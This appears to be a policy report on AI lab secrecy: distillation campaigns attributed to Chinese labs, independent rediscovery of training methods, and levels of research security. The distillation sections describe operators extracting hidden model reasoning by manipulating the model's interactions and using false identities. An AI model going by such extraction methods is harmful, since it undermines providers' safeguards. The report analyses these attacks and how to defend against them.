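OpenAI made a further accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot but gave no hard evidence.

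Most published replies have come from people outside the accused companies. Alibaba had not responded to the June allegation when China's state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, who called the claim an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Tian once ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. He is right that Chinese firms are not alone in distilling rivals' models. Elon Musk testified in a US court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

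American law has not settled whether distillation is theft. Taking apart a product bought on the open market is a lawful way to learn a trade secret, but distillers often break the terms of service and use false identities. Beck Reed Riden says the nearest precedent is a 2020 appeals case about a bot that copied 43 million insurance quotes in four days. The quotes were public, but the court held that collecting them on that scale could be improper.

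### What governments have done

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation by foreign adversaries on 22 April 2026, according to CNAS. The White House memo, issued a day later, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. In November OpenAI asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

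The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They said distillation made development "significantly shorter" but did not say by how many months.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it only for a later version, and not by mid-2025. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came too late to have had much effect on K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

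### How much does distillation add?

Early experiments found little benefit from training on another model's outputs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged these models about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

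The result was different for reasoning models. For its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two copies of an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, one with reinforcement learning alone and the other on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The first copy solved 47% of the AIME problems and the second solved 73%. However, DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning, while customers of a closed model normally get only a summary of the reasoning.

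In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI compared training on a teacher model's raw reasoning with training on the summaries and final answers that users see. According to 新智元, copies of a student model trained on the raw reasoning generally scored well above copies of the same model trained on the summaries and answers in cybersecurity tests. This supports the decision to hide o1's chain of thought. But the experiment compared two kinds of distillation, so it does not measure how much either adds to a model trained without distillation.

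The alleged campaigns are far larger than these experiments. Lambert estimated in February that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least a thousand times as many as the 2023 study used. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese labs, and later wrote that its impact was shrinking. Developers mostly use a teacher's replies early in post-training, to give the student initial examples of reasoning. Large-scale reinforcement learning comes afterwards. It works by making the student's own successful attempts more likely, so another model's text can't replace them. The researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the big improvements come from reinforcement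 learning. His company, Zyphra, also distils other models, because that is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples.

Suppose a follower needs two months to prepare its own starting examples and four months for reinforcement learning. Getting the examples from a rival instead would save at most two months. CNAS argues that the saving could be larger, because a student model with a better start can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so learns faster at that stage. CNAS also argues that competitive firms would not put so much effort into distillation unless it helped. Their effort is good evidence that distillation saves money, but weaker evidence that they would be far behind without it. Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but his posts predate Anthropic's September figures, in which the count is 80 times as high.

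There is no good estimate of how many months distillation cuts from the lag. CNAS explains that a direct test would mean training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmark scores can't settle the question either, because a narrowing gap could also come from Chinese firms' own engineering. Distillation may have shortened both the four months between o1-preview and R1 and the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found in 2026.

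### Selling access or holding the model back

Hidden reasoning is difficult to protect because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the service must keep some record of it. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the security company Xint reported in October 2026 that a flaw in how OpenAI condensed these records let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. In the campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September, the operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating the model's own interactions, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases.

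Labs can make copying harder. OpenAI has banned up to tens of thousands of accounts in a single week, and Anthropic requires some suspicious users to prove their identity. But these measures can put off honest customers. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would give worse answers to any customer wrongly suspected. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, warned the US Senate that some defences could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from other threats, such as hacking and insiders.

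A lab can avoid much of this copying by not selling the model widely. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, but distillers had easier targets. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up copying the hacking skills of Fable, a public model with stronger safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model. A lab therefore gains less from restricting its model if a competitor sells one that is nearly as good.

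Lambert suggests that a lab worried enough about distillation could offer its best models only inside its own products, but he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling direct access soon. A lab that did so would lose a lot of revenue. Suppose a model on general sale earns $500 million a month and stays ahead for six months, bringing in $3 billion. If restricting it would extend the lead to nine months, the restricted version would have to earn about $333 million a month to match that. A lab might accept less if the model also speeds up AI research, since selling it would give rivals the same help.

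## How often do rivals find the same method themselves?

A lab that keeps all its staff, guards its networks and restricts access to its model can still lose a secret if another lab works out the same method. Several times, AI labs have announced the same advance within months of one another. It is much harder to establish whether they reached it independently, or how many methods only one lab has found.

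### Multiple discovery

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time, as Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that these cases suggest a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers work on the same problem. Frontier labs largely meet both conditions, since they read the same papers, use similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks.

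Even if rediscovery is "almost inevitable", it can take decades. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century British scientist who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. At a time when few people were working on electricity, Cavendish found the law of electrical force about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it, and the relation between current and voltage 46 years before Georg Ohm did.

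Merton also warned that we usually know which scientists made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. If too few people work on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable" for a time. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of finding a method within a year. A single rival will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

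### Chinchilla

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most extra compute on size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, after training more than 400 models of various sizes, DeepMind concluded that size and text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind attributed the earlier result partly to a learning-rate schedule that didn't match the amount of text, which made extra text look less useful than it was.

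DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%.

Buck gives no dates or source for the claim that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this rule, but the published models narrow down the possible dates a little.

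| Model and date of paper | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher, December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Meta | 175 billion | 180 billion | 1.0 |
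| Llama 65B, February 2023 | Meta | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |

OpenAI probably didn't know the rule when it trained GPT-3, so it could have kept the rule secret for about two years at most. Anthropic may not have found the rule independently, because one of its founders, Jared Kaplan, was a lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper. The founders could have brought the idea with them or worked it out soon afterwards.

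PaLM and OPT-175B may be examples of the failures that Merton said go unrecorded. Google trained PaLM and Meta trained OPT-175B before DeepMind's paper came out, and both used far less text than the rule recommends. Google did so even though it had the same parent company as DeepMind. Neither case is conclusive, since Meta was copying GPT-3 and Google may have had other reasons to want a very large model. But if Buck is right, three of these five developers knew the rule by early 2022 and the other two may not have. Meta trained its first Llama models on far more text for their size. They came out 11 months after DeepMind's paper, which the Llama paper cites.

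### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

On the same day, 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot each released a paper on training a reasoning model, so neither can have learned the method from the other's paper.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Reward for a maths answer | Fixed rules check the final answer | A trained model compares the answer with the correct one |
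| Reward for code | Tests and compiler feedback | Automatically generated tests |
| Training algorithm | GRPO | A variant of online mirror descent |
| Second network to predict the score | No | No |
| Tree search | Tried and abandoned | Not used |
| Control of length | None described for the main training | Penalty for long answers |
| Score on AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| Weights | Released | Not released |

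The central step is nearly the same in both. The model writes several answers to one problem, and the developer compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, gives answer i this advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, and four attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the developer needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Moonshot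 also subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, and it added a penalty for moving too far from the previous version of the model.

Much of this method was already public. DeepSeek described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Moonshot adapted mirror descent from older research on optimisation. In November 2024 the American non-profit Ai2 published its own version of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, though its models did not produce long chains of thought like o1's.

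The differences in the table suggest that DeepSeek and Moonshot did most of the work separately. Both had seen o1 and knew that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, so they were less independent of OpenAI than of each other. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, later recalled that more than a year earlier the company had seen long chains of thought work in a small model trained on arithmetic. Moonshot had prioritized other work because long answers were expensive to generate. OpenAI's release therefore seems to have changed Moonshot's priorities more than its knowledge.

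About a week after R1's release, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is unusually good evidence, because Chen knew o1's method and had little reason to flatter a competitor. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, but both can be true, since distillation doesn't reveal the training method. Outsiders can't check how closely the two methods match, because OpenAI has never published o1's.

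Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models in late 2024, before R1's paper appeared. Counting DeepSeek's preview and an early mathematics model from Moonshot, at least four developers had shown reasoning models within about three months of o1-preview. Some may have used other methods, such as training on written examples of reasoning.

### One publisher is enough

When several labs know a method, it stays secret only until the most open of them describes it. Once DeepMind published Chinchilla's rule, OpenAI and Anthropic could not keep it from Meta. Within days of R1's paper, researchers at Berkeley reproduced its basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing.

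A rival that would take 20 months on average to find a method alone can expect to wait 10 months if one other lab works at the same rate and publishes whatever it finds, and five months if three other labs do. A lab that has just caught up also has less reason than the leader to keep the method secret, because it has no exclusive advantage to protect and publishing can bring it recruits and prestige at the leader's expense.

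Chinese labs have often played this part. Their technical reports introduced several techniques that other developers now use or build on.

| Technique | Described by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Reinforcement learning without a second network |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Compresses the keys and values a model keeps in memory |
| DAPO | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, March 2025 | Makes GRPO more stable and skips problems that teach nothing |
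| MuonClip | Moonshot, July 2025 | Keeps an efficient training algorithm, Muon, stable in very large runs |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Makes long texts cheaper by comparing each token with fewer others |

Moonshot used DeepSeek's latent attention in its Kimi K2 model. It also based MuonClip on Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan published in late 2024, so Chinese and American researchers learn from each other. A publication date is only the latest possible date of discovery, and an American lab may have secretly used any of these techniques for months before publication.

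It is uncertain whether Chinese labs still disclose as much in late 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all released weights that year, but weights don't include the training recipe. The latest Transparency Index covers 2025, so it would not show whether technical reports have become less detailed since then. The labs were never fully open. Moonshot withheld k1.5's weights, and by 2025 Alibaba was withholding those of its largest Qwen models. Buck notes that developers of open-weight models also keep their training data mixes secret, though he doubts that this matters much. As these labs get closer to the frontier, they will have more to lose by publishing.

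### Two refutations of one hypothesis

AI systems that do research could make rediscovery faster still. The most striking example so far concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture in theoretical computer science about a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that they all need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

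On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic posted its own within hours. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and called OpenAI's work independent and concurrent. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm also on 16 October, which would mean that neither company had a lead.

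Both algorithms count the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists, and both papers give the same bound on the running time, 2^O(n log log n / √log n). These similarities could mean that two models followed the same natural path through the published literature, or that one company had a hint from the other.

Rivals could have received a hint. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), so every rival knew that famous problems in the field were being solved. OpenAI also told outside theorists about the refutation before the 26 October release, according to the theorists' *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. Novaknown reports that the theorists had signed no confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's date of 16 October makes a leak from them less likely, but Anthropic published that date only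 after OpenAI's announcement.

One match is also weak evidence of how often such matches occur. OpenAI's models solved 372 problems for the 6 October release, under 10% of those they tried, so they must have tried more than 3,700. If Anthropic was running a similar search, the two labs were likely to solve at least one of the same problems, and one this famous was especially likely to be among them. To estimate a rate, we would need to know how many of the 372 problems Anthropic's models had also solved, and how many they had tried and failed to solve.

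### Would AI also rediscover training methods?

The refutation has no immediate use in training a model. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to research by AI, because a program can check a finished proof with little computation. Both companies used one such program, Lean. A new training method, by contrast, needs experiments on expensive chips, and results from small models may not hold in large ones.

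Suppose a lab would need eight months to rediscover a training method, four for thinking and programming and four for experiments. AI that made the thinking and programming ten times faster would cut the total to 4.4 months. Only better experiments or more chips could shorten the experimental phase.

Faster rediscovery would not necessarily make a lead less valuable, because the leader's research would speed up too. Under the formula from the start of this report, when efficiency triples every year, a six-month lead is equivalent to multiplying the leader's compute by about 1.7. If AI doubled the speed of both research and rediscovery, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the lead would last three months, but the multiplier would still be 9^(3/12), or about 1.7. The two effects would no longer cancel out if only the leader had the best AI researcher.

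A lab that sells its best model may be giving all its customers the same ideas. Hall describes in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* how a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers at the University of California produced separate proofs in July 2026 with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They used it in different ways, but the shared model makes it hard to call the discoveries fully independent. Competing labs mostly use their own models, but those models were trained on much of the same public text and may tend towards similar ideas.

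Once a result is published, others can quickly build on it before they would have found it independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within two days of OpenAI's release.

### Can a lab prove its independence?

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, illustrates the difficulty. In September 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced that they had found a singularity, a point where part of the fluid begins to move infinitely fast. OpenAI announced its own result 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company said its effort had begun on 1 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex in their work,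 and Buckmaster said they had made their main progress in August.

Buckmaster asked whether that use could have contributed to OpenAI's result. OpenAI investigated and said the pair's recent activity could not have influenced its model or the proof. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a similar dispute over an enzyme system that Anthropic had announced. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre had given Claude unpublished drafts on similar systems, and Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts. Neither researcher claimed to have proof, and in both cases the company held most of the records that could settle the dispute.

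Similar details are sometimes evidence of copying. If two labs make the same arbitrary choice, such as an odd setting that doesn't affect the result, one probably got it from the other. A shared mistake is weaker evidence than it seems, since Merton notes that scientists have also made the same errors independently. Different designs, like those of R1 and k1.5, suggest separate work, but a lab can take the main idea from a rival and develop the details itself.

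Outsiders can't make even this comparison when training methods are secret. Both labs would have to disclose their methods before either could show that it had worked independently. Under American trade secret law, independent development is a defence against a claim of theft, so companies have a reason to keep dated records, but these normally become public only if a case reaches court.

A lab could establish the date of a discovery without revealing the method. That day, it would publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document describing the method. Anyone who later saw the document could recompute the code and confirm that the lab had written the document by that date. If Anthropic had done this on 16 October, nobody would need to take its word for the date. The hash would still not show whether an employee had heard about the idea from a friend at OpenAI.

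## Could much stricter secrecy produce a longer lead?

Frontier labs withhold their papers, but in most other ways they work like ordinary technology companies. They hire quickly, let many engineers search the same code, and usually sell their best models within months. Their record therefore can't show how long a lead would last at a lab that guarded its methods as closely as a government guards a weapon design.

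### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's security in 2023, argued for that kind of protection in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He assumed that better methods make compute about 3.2 times as productive every year. At that rate, several years of unshared progress would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He thought American export controls on chips, by comparison, raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, because nearly all frontier research took place inside companies that had stopped publishing.

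He also predicted that within 12 to 24 months these companies would leak the key breakthroughs for human-level AI to the Chinese government. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and he saw almost no background checks or internal barriers. But he thought the secrets could be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough. The lab could vet those people, watch them closely and separate them from everyone else. Stopping a determined state would also take government help, including security clearances and the threat of prison for leakers.

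Aschenbrenner's example of successful secrecy is quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. People in the business told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their edge. Secrecy is easier for them than for AI labs, because they don't sell their models to the public or advertise what the models can do.

He also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. A German measurement in early 1941 wrongly ruled graphite out, and the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes that Fermi's results would have exposed the error and that the wrong choice doomed the German bomb. He probably puts too much weight on one measurement, since another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon traced the problem to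 impurities in the graphite. Even so, a secret can matter a lot when the few people a rival has working on a question get it wrong. An AI developer can learn from many competitors and needs only one of them to publish the right answer.

### His predictions after two years

The 24 months ended in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner had named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI showed o1-preview. So a Chinese company did get a key method within that period. But nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole it, and OpenAI's chief research officer credited DeepSeek with finding some of the core ideas independently, which better security at OpenAI would not have prevented.

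The lead of several years has not appeared either. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, that lead is equivalent to having about twice the compute (10^(0.5 × 7/12) ≈ 2.0). A tenfold advantage would require a lead of two years, and a hundredfold advantage would require four years.

He could reply that the gap is small because the labs leaked, and undiscovered theft might explain some of it. Buck's simpler explanation is that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models are close behind despite having less compute and worse data, though distillation makes the gap in methods look smaller than it is.

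### One request at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical Dr. Chen, who helps decide which training data a lab should prepare next. Another team has a secret recipe for training models with much less compute, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. At a lab with no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

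| Level | Attackers it should stop | What Chen receives | What an attacker gets from her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The full recipe, from an internal repository | Any team's insights |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A summary, if the other team's leader agrees | Her team's work and the summary |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A summary with the techniques removed, sent through a monitored channel | The same, but repeated requests to other teams set off an alert |
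| 4 | Most standard operations by leading states | A summary with a hidden mark unique to her, after two people approve it | The same, but the mark helps trace a leak |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A summary on removable media, after a security officer reviews it | The same, with no digital path to the other team |

At level 2, Chen stops seeing the recipe because the lab starts to compartmentalize, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their job requires. Managers judge what that is. At level 3, each team's secrets have a codeword and a separate confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the boundaries. At level 4, each team's data has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks any document Chen writes from the summary and restricts where she can send it.

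At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. The two teams use separate, shielded buildings and separate suppliers, and nobody may be on both teams. Staff can't work on the insights from home, and there are travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could reach levels 1 and 2 quickly. Level 3 brings noticeable constraints, but security-conscious defence contractors already accept similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how a lab works substantially, and the lab might need government help with some measures, such as vetting staff to official standards. Secure buildings and clearances can take years to arrange, so a lab would have to start before it has a secret that needs this much protection.

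The levels mainly address theft and leaks. They also limit what a departing employee can take, because someone who worked in one compartment knows only part of the method. They don't stop other labs from rediscovering the method. With the illustrative rates in the waiting-time model, completely preventing secrets from spreading through staff and theft would lengthen the average wait for an unpublished secret from 3.0 to 4.8 months. Also keeping the product off the market would raise it to 8 months.

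### What the labs do now

OpenAI has used some compartmentalization since at least its work on o1, when employees could discuss the project only with colleagues who also had access. Limiting employees to projects they are specifically cleared for is known as "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which cites the Financial Times. The company has also added biometric checks and keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection.

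*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Meta's superintelligence group works in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

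Former OpenAI staff describe much weaker protection. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the company stored most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. One source said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security.

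By these accounts, OpenAI has some features of RAND's level 3, but the open repository falls short of the need-to-know rule at level 2. No outsider has published a full assessment of any lab. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Google has stated that its Gemini 2.5 model was "aligned with RAND SL2", but SL2 is a level on RAND's older scale for protecting weights. Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, which suggests that these companies still put few limits on what their technical staff can learn.

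### What stricter secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner gives a 10% slowdown as an example of how security might affect a lab, but doesn't claim to have measured it. RAND's experts agreed that the highest security levels would be expensive but not on whether the protection was worth it, and the study doesn't estimate the cost. A few events show that security does take staff and time from other work. OpenAI's transferred engineers can't do their old jobs at the same time, and Anthropic said in November that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

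How much a 10% slowdown hurts a lab depends on the rival. Suppose, as in the example above, that stricter secrecy lengthens a lab's lead from 3.0 months to 4.8 over a company that can only copy. At 90% of its old speed, the lab makes as much progress in 4.8 months as it used to make in 4.3, so its lead is still larger than before. But the same lab loses 1.2 months of progress a year against a rival that does its own research at the lab's old speed. The leading American labs are rivals of this second kind, often only weeks or a few months apart. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, since all the labs might gain if they all accepted the slowdown, but each would suffer by going first. The former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

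Secrecy between teams slows a lab's research partly by causing duplicated work. Suppose two teams each test one idea a week from a list of ten, and only one idea works. If they share results and never repeat a test, they find it after 3 weeks on average. If neither knows what the other has tried, they need 3.85 weeks, or 28% longer. This example leaves out ideas that help only in combination, which teams may also miss if they can't see each other's work.

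Strict rules could also make hiring harder. AI Frontiers expects measures such as isolated networks to put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture, and DeepMind may already have lost people over its publication rules. Having to live on site and ask permission to travel would be a much bigger change than having a paper delayed. A lab that pays enough might still fill its posts, but nobody has published figures on how many researchers would refuse to work under such rules.

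A lab that hides its methods also gets less help from outsiders. When DeepSeek published its attention technique, Moonshot used it at large scale, and DeepSeek could learn from the results. Outsiders can't test or improve techniques that a lab keeps secret. The lab can still read what everyone else publishes, so this disadvantage stays small until its competitors stop publishing too.

### The Manhattan Project

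General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. He relaxed this rule at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb and had to solve the project's hardest problems, after Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let them discuss one another's work.

The physicist Richard Feynman later gave a rough measure of how much the secrecy rules could slow work. Technicians at Los Alamos were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. Not all of the gain came from knowing the purpose, because they had also found better ways to organise the work. The figures also rest on Feynman's recollection of one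 small group.

The secrecy failed to keep out Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb. They learned much of this through their own work on the bomb, so a strict need-to-know rule would not have kept it from them. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Estimates of the time saved by spying usually range from one to two years. The Soviets still needed much of those four years to produce the uranium and plutonium. Similarly, a lab that stole a training method would have little use for it without chips.

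*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the share of spies among the project's thousand most important employees at about 0.5%. If the same share applied at an AI lab and each person's chance of being a spy were independent, the chance of at least one spy among n people would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one is a spy |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% |
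| 100 | 39% |
| 30 | 14% |

An intelligence agency would focus on the people who know the most, so a small group could contain a larger share of spies than this. Thorough vetting would lower that share. Either way, a lab gains far more by cutting the group from 200 people to 30 than from 2,000 to 200, because a group of 200 is still more likely than not to include a spy.

### Fewer people, faster progress

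Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have broad access to the leading American lab's secrets through 2026. The lab could cut this number to 200 and then to about 100 as AI took over more of the research in 2027. Dean wrote the forecast for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems (an "intelligence explosion"). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, again expects the explosion in 2027.

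AI already does part of this work. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Anthropic figures reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). A lab could run thousands of copies of such a researcher without revealing its methods to any more people.

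Faster research would also make each month of lead worth more effective compute. When efficiency triples every year, a three-month lead multiplies effective compute by 3^(3/12), or about 1.3. The table shows how this multiplier grows as progress speeds up.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 3× | 1.3× |
| About three times as fast | 30× | 2.3× |
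| Ten times as fast | About 59,000× | 15.6× |

The last row corresponds to an estimate by Chan and colleagues, who calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI fully automated AI research and nothing else held it back. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The estimate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which they say is very uncertain. A shortage of chips for experiments could also prevent the speedup, as could the length of training runs, which can take three months or more.

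### Keeping the best model inside

A lab that uses its best model for research has reasons not to sell access to it. In August 2025, AI Frontiers cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad but would stay unreleased for months, and questioned why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. If the lab never sells access, rivals can't distil the model and may not know what it can do.

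Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard similar reasons when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twelve mentioned keeping a competitive advantage, and ten mentioned limited compute, since a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. These views may not be typical, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed only 25.

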